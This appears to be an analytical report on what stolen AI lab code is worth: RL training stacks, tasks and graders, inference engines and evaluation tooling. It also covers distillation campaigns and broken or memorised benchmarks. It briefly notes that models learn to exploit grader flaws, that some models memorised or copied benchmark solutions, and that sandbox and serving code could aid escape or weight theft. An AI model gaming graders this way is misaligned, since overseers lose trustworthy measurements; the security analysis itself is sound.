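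Ai2's largest Olmo 3 reasoning model shows a similar pattern. It beat Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B by 78.1 to 70.9 on AIME 2025 and by 68.1 to 37.3 on a test of following detailed instructions, but lost by 57.5 to 67.3 on GPQA and by 83.3 to 90.2 on an older version of LiveCodeBench. Ai2 had used about a sixth as many training tokens as Alibaba, and reinforcement learning can't easily make up for science that a model didn't learn in pretraining, so a better reinforcement-learning codebase might not have closed the gap on GPQA.

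These comparisons are with other open-weight models from 2025, mostly on tests with short, checkable answers. INTELLECT-3 was trained on software-engineering and web-search tasks, but its results include no test of long work with tools. Published work has since moved to larger models, including one with a trillion weights in *Ring-Zero* (2026). Nobody has publicly matched a frontier lab's training for tasks that take an agent hours, so the value of a stolen recipe for that training is much less certain.

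### Tasks and graders

A reinforcement-learning task needs a question, an environment to work in and a grader. INTELLECT-3's public collection gives an idea of the quantities involved:

- 21,200 mathematics problems
- 8,600 programming problems, each with up to 15 tests
- 29,300 science questions
- 11,600 logic puzzles and games
- 2,200 web-research questions
- software-engineering tasks, with more than 20,000 container images of real projects

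For a software-engineering task, the model gets a copy of a project with a known bug and up to 200 turns to fix it. The grader then runs the project's tests to check whether the right ones pass. The same task and grader can also be used for evaluation.

Even simple graders need work. Prime Intellect's rule for checking mathematics answers rejected a noticeable number of correct ones, so a second model reviewed every answer the rule had marked wrong. The grader also had to ignore any attempt in which the sandbox crashed, so that the model didn't lose points for a hardware fault. A model can also learn to exploit a flaw in a grader instead of solving the task. A lab that has trained several models against the same grader has probably found and fixed many such flaws, and a thief would get those fixes with the code.

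Anyone can download more than 500 environments from Prime Intellect's public hub. Competition mathematics and short programming problems are plentiful, so a thief would gain little from more of them. Tasks written by specialists or built from a company's internal work would be much harder to replace. The frontier labs have not published how many of these tasks they have or how good their graders are.

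Stolen tasks are useful only if they are about as hard as the thief's model can manage. With k attempts at a task and a probability p of solving it each time, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a task 10% of the time learns something from 81% of groups of 16 attempts. At a 1% success rate that falls to 15%, and at 0.1% to under 2%. A thief with a weak model would waste most of its computation on tasks a lab had prepared for a much stronger model. Partial credit for unfinished work would help, if the grader supports it.

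Tasks also become too easy as models improve. ScaleRL permanently drops any task that the model solves at least 90% of the time. Tasks that are too easy for one lab's model might therefore still help train the model of a rival a year behind, so how long stolen tasks stay useful depends on the thief's model as well as on what others publish.

### From o1-preview to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. OpenAI had kept the details of its method secret, so the interval is the best public evidence of how long a major reinforcement-learning secret lasts.

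Four months is probably too low an estimate of the time a thief would gain from a secret that nobody else knows exists. After o1-preview came out, rivals knew that long reasoning trained with reinforcement learning worked and was worth funding. Before that, a lab would have had to choose it from many ideas that might have failed. Someone who had stolen OpenAI's code a year before the release would have learned both the method and that it worked, and could have gained much more than four months.

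DeepSeek had already developed part of R1's method itself, having published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. A lab without that experience might have taken longer. R1's release shows that DeepSeek could produce a comparable kind of model, but not that it knew everything OpenAI did.

Running the method was fairly cheap once DeepSeek had worked it out. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early version of R1, at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the computation for pretraining. At $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost $200,000. They also cite OpenAI's statement that o3 used more than ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning as o1. As these runs grow, a recipe that avoids a failed run becomes more valuable, but fewer thieves can afford to use it at full scale.

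The later steps took less time. DAPO, which had R1's published paper to work from, appeared about two months after R1, and successful methods now reach free engines in about a month. A thief who stole the settings behind a visible new ability would have perhaps two to four months before public versions caught up. There is no comparable case for estimating how long the advantage would last if the stolen setting left no visible trace.

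### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A rival may be able to get what it wants through distillation, by training its own model on the finished model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and distilling another company's model is legitimate if the licence allows it. Before starting reinforcement learning on INTELLECT-3, for example, Prime Intellect fine-tuned it on public datasets that included reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

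Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the models, including about 150,000 by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Claude was not commercially available in China, so the companies allegedly used services that resell access. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

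Fortune (2026) treated these claims as allegations. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms, but outsiders can't check this. Anthropic also used the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which it had long supported. Still, Anthropic's account is the most detailed available of what a rival would try to copy.

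According to Anthropic, the companies sought more than finished answers from Claude. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against written criteria, using it as a grader for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind answers it had already given. Other prompts can produce tens of thousands of new training tasks. Distillation can therefore replace some of the tasks and graders that a thief might otherwise steal.

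DeepSeek and MiniMax may have used their exchanges for different purposes. If all 150,000 of DeepSeek's exchanges had been grading requests, they would have covered only about 37 steps of a run the size of INTELLECT-3's. That is too few for a large training run but could be enough to train or check a separate grader. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be a substantial dataset. If they averaged 5,000 tokens each, which is a guess, they would contain 65 billion tokens, about 30% as many as INTELLECT-3's first fine-tuning stage.

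Distillation does not reveal the engine, the algorithm's settings or the record of failed runs. It also can't reproduce a grader exactly, since asking a model for a score doesn't show which private tests the lab used in training. A developer distilling a model sees only the behaviour it thinks to ask about, and has to start again when a better model comes out. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

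Distillation mostly helps a developer catch up, but reinforcement learning can then improve the student further. INTELLECT-3 scored well above DeepSeek-R1, one of its teachers, in mathematics and programming, but below it on GPQA. It also started from a different base model, so reinforcement learning doesn't account for the whole difference. A developer with a free engine, a published recipe and access to a strong teacher can therefore make a lot of progress without stealing any code.

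Anthropic says all three campaigns focused on its models' most distinctive strengths: agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. Open runs have also given the least evidence of catching up in these areas. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it supports the view that private methods matter most in training for long agent tasks. It also shows that rivals may have a cheaper way to get some of the benefit of those methods than breaking into a repository.

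### Engine, settings and tasks on the five tests

The engine is the part most useful to an intruder who wants the weights. It has to send new weights from the training chips to the generating chips throughout the run. For a model the size of INTELLECT-3, it would send about 212 gigabytes roughly every 25 minutes, at two bytes per weight. The code shows where those transfers go and which commands start them. It also shows how the sandboxes keep untrusted programs away from the rest of the cluster, which could help someone escape one.

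| Test | Engine | Algorithm settings | Tasks and graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the public equivalent | Small for runs on hundreds of chips, probably larger for huge runs and long agent tasks | Small to moderate for mathematics and programming, unknown for long agent tasks | Small for competition problems, probably large for specialist and agent tasks |
| Share of the value in the code | Medium, because large runs also need experienced staff | High, especially with logs of failed runs | High for questions and graders, lower where container images or outside services are stored elsewhere |
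| Portability | Low to medium, because of links to the lab's cluster and sandboxes | Medium, since the best values vary with the model and engine | High, if the thief's model can solve the tasks some of the time |
| Shelf life | Probably under a year | Two to four months once rivals can see the result, possibly much longer if they can't | Until the thief's model solves nearly all of them or similar tasks become public |
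| Use as a step to further theft | High | Low | Low, unless the containers hold access keys or private company code |

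## Inference stacks

Free inference engines such as vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM can already serve the largest open models well. A thief would therefore want a private stack mainly for extra efficiency, which matters only to someone serving a lot of tokens. An intruder also has a separate reason to want the stack's code, because the stack handles the model's weights.

### How a server answers a request

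Serving a request has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and saves intermediate results for each token in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recalculating them. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic, while decode needs little per token but requires the chip to read the weights and the user's whole KV cache from memory each time.

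Batching serves many requests with each read of the weights, but each user's answer arrives more slowly. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research company, measures this tradeoff on many chips. Its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports a peak of 1,376 tokens per second per chip, which falls to 74 if every user has to receive 50 tokens per second. On the H200, which has more memory, throughput falls from 2,965 to 982.

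Keeping the KV cache between requests reduces prefill work. In a long conversation, each new message comes with the entire history, but a server that still has the cache needs to process only the new part. Many operators also run prefill and decode on separate chips so that one user's long prompt doesn't interrupt other users' answers.

Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, which speeds up memory reads and arithmetic. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), a mix of 8-bit and 4-bit numbers produced 13,386 output tokens per second per chip, 47% more than a mix of 16-bit and 8-bit. Quantisation can also make answers worse. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly lower with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones, but the mathematics test it used was too easy to reveal much.

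In speculative decoding, a small model, or an extra part of the main one, predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step. In one test by Patel and colleagues, this cut the cost of a million tokens from $0.251 to $0.057. It helps less with large batches, which leave the chip little spare computing capacity for checking predictions.

Expert parallelism works much as it does in training. DeepSeek R1 has about 670 billion weights, so each chip holds about 21 billion if 32 chips share one copy, or 84 billion if eight do. Spreading the weights over more chips leaves each chip less to read for every token. With few users, though, some experts get too many tokens and others none. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that adding servers to one such setup also raises the output of each server, which favours large operators.

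| Technique | Effect on cost per token | Effect on delay |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Lower | Longer |
| Reusing the KV cache | Lower | Shorter wait for the first token |
| Separate chips for prefill and decode | Usually lower | Fewer interruptions |
| Quantisation | Lower | Shorter |
| Speculative decoding | Much lower at high speeds, less so with large batches | Shorter gaps between tokens |
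| Expert parallelism | Lower with many users | Shorter with many users |

### The public engines in 2026

No public engine is the fastest in every setup. The table shows each chip's best result on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights. The results come from the July 2026 edition of SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* and are given in output tokens per second per chip, at two per-user speeds.

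| Chip | 75 tokens per second per user | 100 tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA B200 | 255 (TensorRT-LLM) | 117 (TensorRT-LLM) |
| NVIDIA B300 | 247 (SGLang) | 193 (SGLang) |
| AMD MI355X | 91 (ATOM, AMD's own engine) | 57 (SGLang) |

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that replays 393 recorded sessions of SemiAnalysis staff using Claude Code. Requests to DeepSeek V4 in these tests had a median length of 88,000 tokens. On another open model, MiniMax M3, TensorRT-LLM on the B300 came first, but vLLM had similar throughput and produced the first token sooner. On Qwen3.5, SGLang also produced the first token much sooner than TensorRT-LLM.

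NVIDIA and AMD engineers helped tune the software for these benchmarks, so an ordinary team would probably get worse results. The benchmarks also leave out the labs' private engines. Patel and colleagues say the top labs combine 4-bit numbers, separation of prefill and decode, and wide expert parallelism. Public engines on NVIDIA chips can also combine all three, so any private advantage is more likely to come from tuning than from a technique nobody else has.

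The public engines also improve quickly on new hardware. TensorRT-LLM's peak throughput on NVIDIA's GB200 rose by 20% in just over a month, and SGLang's throughput on the B200 doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. On the older H200, TensorRT-LLM's single-server results hadn't changed in four months because they were already close to the chip's theoretical limit. A thief with older chips might therefore gain little from a stolen engine.

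Labs probably still have an advantage in serving long agent sessions, since they had large amounts of such traffic before this benchmark existed. Quilici and colleagues count more than 50 public improvements that their tests prompted. For example, SGLang had been compiling a new routine for nearly every prompt length, and fixing this raised output by 27%. Another fix corrected a fault that put cached data in the wrong place. Before that fix, the model found only 2 of 128 hidden facts in a test with a 127,500-token shared prompt, and afterwards it found all of them. A thief would get a lab's fixes for problems like these along with the code, but developers of the public engines are now finding many of them too.

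### How closely SGLang matched DeepSeek

DeepSeek released several components of its serving system in the last week of February 2025 and described the whole system on 1 March, but it did not release the complete engine. The SGLang team then tried to reproduce the system's performance. Their attempt gives some idea of what the missing code was worth once the design was public.

DeepSeek's *Day 6* explains the design. Each layer of the model has 256 experts, and DeepSeek added 32 spare copies to even out the load, for a total of 288. A prefill unit had four servers with eight chips each, so every chip held nine of these experts. A decode unit had 18 servers, with two experts per chip. DeepSeek split each batch in half so that the chips could calculate for one half while data for the other half moved between chips. Three programs balanced the load of prompts, answers and experts.

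The SGLang team published its results nine weeks later in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). The team used DeepSeek's released components on 12 commercial cloud servers with 96 H100 chips in total. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips.

The table gives tokens per second per server. DeepSeek's production figures come from a day of real traffic and its test figures from a published performance profile.

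| | DeepSeek, production | DeepSeek, test | SGLang, measured | SGLang, partly simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, without cached tokens | 32,206 | 62,713 | 50,302 | 59,337 |
| Decode | 14,800 | 18,598 | 22,282 | 17,373 |
| Servers used for decode | 18 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Cached tokens per request in decode | 4,989 | 4,096 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Requests per chip in decode | Not published | 128 | 256 | 128 |

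SGLang's measured decode figure is higher than either of DeepSeek's, but its workload was easier because each request had less than half as much cached text as DeepSeek's production traffic, which left room for larger batches. With a workload closer to DeepSeek's test, SGLang was 6.6% slower. In prefill it was 20% slower, and the team attributed most of that gap to uneven use of the experts. When they simulated a perfectly even load, the gap fell to about 5%.

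Neither system's test figures reflect performance in a working service. The SGLang team tested prefill on four servers and decode on nine, although the cluster had only 12 in total, and assumed in each test that the other phase would never cause a delay. DeepSeek's prefill throughput in production was about half its test result.

Several things remained unmatched:

- SGLang could not yet combine speculative decoding fully with the rest of its design. The team imitated the extra work and assumed that 70% of the guesses would be correct.
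- Users would have waited two to five seconds for the first token, then about a tenth of a second for each one after that. That is 10 tokens per second, against 20 to 22 in DeepSeek's service.
- The team tuned the placement of experts on text like the test text. Real traffic changes, and good placement mattered a great deal: it made decode 2.5 times as fast.
- The cluster was too small for long prompts.

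In later public work, the vLLM team reports serving DeepSeek's model at about 2,200 tokens per second per H200, or 17,600 for an eight-chip server. Uneven expert loads have been harder to eliminate, and LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes two new methods for reducing the imbalance.

A thief with DeepSeek's full engine in March 2025 might have saved a couple of months of work and gained up to about 25% in prefill performance, plus working speculative decoding. The advantage would have been larger if DeepSeek had published nothing, since outsiders would have had to work out the design as well as build it. Closed labs publish much less about their stacks, so their code is probably worth more than this case suggests.

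### What a 20% gain is worth

Suppose stolen code lets each chip serve 20% more tokens than the best public engine. If a thief's serving bill is B, the saving is

B(1 − 1/1.2) = B/6.

DeepSeek supplies a real volume to try this on. In the 24 hours to midday on 28 February 2025, it processed 608 billion input tokens, 56% of them from its cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. It used an average of 226.75 servers. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost was

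226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072.

A 20% gain would have saved $14,512 a day, or about $5.3 million a year. DeepSeek calculated that the day's tokens would have earned $562,027 at its full R1 prices, so the saving would have raised the theoretical profit by only 3%. Its actual revenue was much lower, partly because many users paid nothing.

The table applies the same formula to other thieves. The second row uses the $0.45 per million tokens that SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives for chips rented from a specialist cloud company. The last row is hypothetical.

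| Thief | Serving bill per year | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| No model to serve | $0 | $0 |
| Serves a billion tokens a day | $164,000 | $27,000 |
| Serves DeepSeek's volume | $31.8 million | $5.3 million |
| Rival with a very large service | $5 billion | $833 million |

The thief in the first row would have no use for the code except to sell it. Downloading an open model would not help a thief who has no users to serve. For a small service, the engineers' pay would exceed the saving. Even at DeepSeek's volume, if ten engineers costing $500,000 a year each took six months to adapt the code, their pay would use up nearly half the first year's saving.

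The saving also stops when public engines catch up. The recent 20% gain on the GB200 suggests that might take two months. In that case, a thief serving DeepSeek's volume would save less than $900,000 in total. A large rival would save about $139 million, but only if it could switch engines immediately.

Serving code can also make reinforcement learning cheaper, so a lab without customers could still benefit from a stolen copy. With 20% more output from each server, INTELLECT-3's run could have generated its attempts on 37 servers instead of 44, cutting the total number of servers by about 12%.

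### Code written for other chips

The fastest parts of an engine are small programs, called kernels, that engineers write for a particular chip. They may not run on another company's chips at all, and code that does run can be extremely slow. SemiAnalysis reports that when DeepSeek V4 came out, SGLang ran so slowly on AMD chips that AMD's engineers were able to make it more than 100 times as fast within 26 days. Quilici and colleagues found SGLang more than 20 times as fast on NVIDIA chips as on AMD ones for Qwen3.5 at one speed. The hardware differs too, but software probably accounts for most of a gap that large.

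Even chips from the same company can require new kernels. SGLang's copy of DeepSeek's system at first supported only NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The H20 is a weaker Hopper chip common in China, and LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes another design for it that overlaps calculation and communication differently.

Patel and colleagues say Claude Code runs on Amazon's Trainium chips. A thief with only NVIDIA chips could learn from Anthropic's scheduling and caching code, but would have to replace the kernels. A thief who can buy newer hardware would gain far more from doing so than from a 20% software improvement. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens at $1.19 on the H100 and $0.08 on NVIDIA's GB300, at 40 tokens per second per user. A state-backed lab under export controls may not be able to buy the newer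 chips.

### A possible route to the weights

Serving code might save a thief computing costs, and it could also help them steal the model. The stack has to load the weights and answer outside requests. RAND's 2024 report notes that customers expect a model to be available online at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate it. The source code shows which parts of the system can read the weights and how those parts connect, and an intruder could study it for mistakes without touching the live system. RAND considers it crucial to an AI system's overall security to keep source code confidential, although it doesn't examine serving code specifically.

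The code would also help a thief who had stolen the model's weights. It implements the model's architecture, so the thief would not have to infer the architecture from the weights or adapt a public engine to an unfamiliar design.

The opposing argument draws on a principle of cryptography that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883: a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Weights that are safe only while a lab's serving code stays secret are not very safe, because staff leave, code leaks, and a determined intruder can learn a lot by watching how a system behaves. Many companies run commercial services on vLLM and SGLang, whose code is public. Publishing code also lets outsiders find and report mistakes.

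But the principle is a design rule that real systems often break. Private code may contain access keys or old shortcuts that no outsider has reviewed. Even in a well-designed system, having the source can save an intruder time. How much the source helps depends on the lab's other defences, which outsiders can't see. The risk is plausible, but no publicly reported theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have begun with stolen serving code.

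### Engine and settings on the five tests

The recipe in an inference stack consists of the settings for a particular model and chip: batch sizes, number formats and how to divide the work. These can matter as much as the engine. In one test by Quilici and colleagues, dividing MiniMax M3 poorly across the chips cut throughput by 40% and more than tripled the wait for the first token.

| Test | Engine | Settings |
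|---|---|---|
| Gap to the public equivalent | Small for open models on common NVIDIA chips, probably larger for long agent sessions | Small to moderate |
| Share of the value in the code | High, if the thief has similar chips and enough users | High |
| Portability | Low for kernels, medium for scheduling and caching | Low, because they depend on the model, chips and traffic |
| Shelf life | Weeks to months on new chips, longer for agent traffic | Until the model or chips change |
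| Use as a step to further theft | Potentially high | Low to medium, if they show where the weights are |

Serving code would rank low for most thieves on the first four tests, but the fifth could change that. If the weights are worth W to a thief and the code raises the chance of stealing them by d, the code is worth an extra d × W. For example, if the weights would save the thief a $500 million training run and d is two percentage points, the extra value is $10 million. That is nearly twice what a 20% efficiency gain would save in a year at DeepSeek's volume, and the thief needs no customers to benefit from it. If the lab's other defences make d close to zero, the code is worth little more than its commercial value.

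## Evaluation tooling

A lab's evaluation tooling has three parts. The harness runs a model through a test. The private test items are unpublished questions, with graders to mark the answers. The small-scale measurements are quick tests on small models, which researchers use to choose a dataset or a model design before they pay for a large training run. Good harnesses are available for free. Stealing a private test usually hurts the lab more than it helps the thief. The measurements could be worth a good deal to a rival that trains large models.

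### Public harnesses

Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is an open-source harness for many kinds of test. Harbor is another public harness, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, used for a programming test called SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the organisation fixed a few faults in Harbor, ran OpenAI's Codex agent through it and reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. A private harness would have added little to that work.

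A lab's own evaluation harness is probably better at running thousands of tests at once on unreleased checkpoints. The code for this depends on the lab's cluster and storage, so a thief would have to rewrite much of it.

### The gap on ARC-AGI-3

A harness can still change a score enormously. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, and a model has to work out the rules by playing. In September 2026 its makers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own context management: it keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it grows long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for the semi-private games,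 with costs rounded here to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter with no reasoning effort beat the standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points. Many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness.

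OpenAI had already explained most of this effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with summaries. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

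Both settings are available in OpenAI's public interface, so nobody needs to steal them. A thief with a different model could easily copy the idea by keeping the reasoning and asking for a summary when space runs out. But the gain might be smaller, because OpenAI trains its models to work this way, and that part of the advantage is in the weights. The exact method of condensing a conversation is more of a secret, although the leak of Anthropic's coding assistant exposed how that company handles long sessions.

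### How public tests wear out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the old code, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates to choose the 500.

SWE-bench Verified lasted a year and a half as a measure of frontier coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report. Other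 tests checked for features that were not in the description.

Those faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so honest progress could raise it by only about 2.7 points.

Some models had also memorized answers to the problems. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while working on one of them it recalled the release notes for the software version that contained the fix.

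OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, while a panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

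An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate of roughly 30% may be compatible with this, because it also counted tasks whose tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

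A lab with unpublished, carefully checked problems can avoid much of this. OpenAI now wants more such tests and cites its own GDPval, where professionals write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI describes this approach as resource-intensive.

### What a leaked test costs its owner

A thief who steals a private test avoids paying to write and check its questions and answers, but this saves little by a lab's standards. If each review cost $100, which is a guess, the 5,100 reviews behind SWE-bench Verified would have cost $510,000. A well-funded rival can afford to write its own test, and might prefer one that suits its own products. A few hundred problems are also too few to teach a model much, and training on them mainly raises the score on those problems. The same items and graders are worth more as part of a large training set.

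The owner can lose the use of the test altogether. If somebody publishes the questions, web crawlers will collect them and later models will learn some of the answers. Suppose a model can really solve a share p of the problems and has memorised the answers to a share q, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. Its score will be

p + q(1 − p).

A model that can solve 60% of a test's problems and has memorised the answers to 10% will score 64%. On a 200-problem test, chance alone moves a score by about 3.5 points either way, so nobody would notice the extra four. Researchers could easily credit those points to a new training method and mistakenly use it for the next model. They would also have to run a replacement test on older models before comparing them with new ones.

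The damage depends on what the thief does with the test questions. A rival that keeps them to itself does the owner little harm, because the owner's models never see them. Criminals who publish them when nobody pays would do the most harm. The owner often can't tell which has happened and may have to retire the test anyway. A canary string, a unique marker in each file, is a partial defence. It lets developers remove copies from their training data, but it fails when someone copies a question without the marker.

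Labs should protect test items to keep their own measurements valid, even if a thief would pay little for the items. Safety tests also need secrecy because knowing how a lab grades them could help someone defeat them.

### Which small tests predict large results

Labs choose datasets by comparing small models, so they need tests that rank datasets the same way for small models as for large ones. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often the rankings agree. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three random starts for each combination. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better small models also gave better billion-weight models, as measured by ten multiple-choice tests. The share of pairs for which it did is called decision accuracy, and random guessing would score 50%.

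Models with 150 million weights were right about 80% of the time. Eight methods that fitted a trend through several model sizes were no more accurate with the same amount of computation. The project took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips, or $1.6 million at $2 an hour. The team released all the models.

The choice of test made a large difference. Researchers could identify the better dataset with about 1/100,000 of the full computation when they used ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was little better than a coin flip until the models were nearly full size. Small models get almost everything wrong on hard tests, and their scores are mostly chance. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) shows small models' scores moving in the wrong direction on MATH500, a mathematics test, while improving smoothly on two easier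 tests.

One remedy is to measure the probability the model gives to the right answer, even when it would have chosen another. This raised Magnusson and colleagues' decision accuracy on two programming tests from about 50% to 80%.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, offer a way to find good tests in advance. Their signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores. Their noise is the standard deviation, s, of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints. Dividing both by the average score cancels out if the averages are the same, which leaves roughly

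signal-to-noise ratio = (highest score − lowest score) / s.

Across the tests compared, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy. More questions didn't always help. Using only 16 of the subjects in MMLU, the academic knowledge test, gave better decisions than using the full set. The table compares decision accuracy under the usual score and under one based on the probability of the right answer, when models with 150 million weights are used to predict the ranking of models with a billion.

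| Test | Usual score | Probability-based score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |

The mathematics result is less impressive than it looks. Heineman and colleagues use the same measure for small and large models when they calculate decision accuracy, so the 90% appears to be how often small models predict which dataset makes correct answers more probable. That may not be the dataset that produces more correct answers. Magnusson and colleagues found that the probability measure did not help them predict which large models would solve more mathematics problems. Their decision accuracy passed 80% only when they used probabilities for the large models too.

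### Newer methods and their limits

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses worked solutions instead of final answers. A small model reads a strong model's solution, and the metric checks whether each next token is among the small model's five most likely guesses. A small model that can't solve a problem may still predict tokens in its solution. On the DataDecide models, a version that gives common tokens more weight reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about 1/100,000 of the target computation. Ordinary test scores needed more than a tenth of the target computation, or roughly 10,000 times as much.

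That figure is probably optimistic, because the team picked the best of 80 measures after seeing the results. No single measure was best for every purpose. The team also did not test data selection for hard reasoning or agent tasks.

Training settings can also change the result of a comparison. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the DCLM dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version. DCLM won at one learning rate and lost at a slightly higher one. The team solved this by training the small models at a far lower learning rate than usual. Across 23 ways of preparing data, the small models' ranking then had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned billion-weight models.

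Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models with as few as 4 million weights can inform model design if researchers try enough combinations of settings. When the team tried four combinations at each model size, they saw no pattern in how error fell with scale. With 256, the pattern was clear enough to predict the error of larger models. Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

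Lourie and colleagues then tested their method on an old question, whether a transformer should normalise its data before or after each main operation. The field took nearly three years to settle on "before". Their small experiments pointed to the same answer using about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-weight model. However, the researchers knew the answer in advance, and one way of extending the trend to much larger models favoured "after". They also warn that the method isn't reliable for choosing training data, since two models with the same prediction error can have different abilities if they learned from different text.

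Predicting a model's exact score is harder than predicting which model will score highest. According to *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), most tests show no predictable trend with scale, and a trend that holds in one setup may fail in another.

### Whether the measurements outrank the harness

These measurements arguably deserve a high ranking because they guide many other decisions. A better test helps a thief with every later choice, whereas a stolen data recipe only contains the results of choices the lab has already made. Lourie and colleagues note that most of the cost of developing a model now comes from experiments rather than the final training run. A test that works on much smaller models would therefore be especially useful to a state-backed lab that is short of chips.

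A simple calculation gives an idea of the value. Suppose a lab makes n independent choices between two options, and the better option always cuts the computation by a factor of m. If a better test raises decision accuracy by d, the average gain, on a multiplying scale, is

mⁿᵈ.

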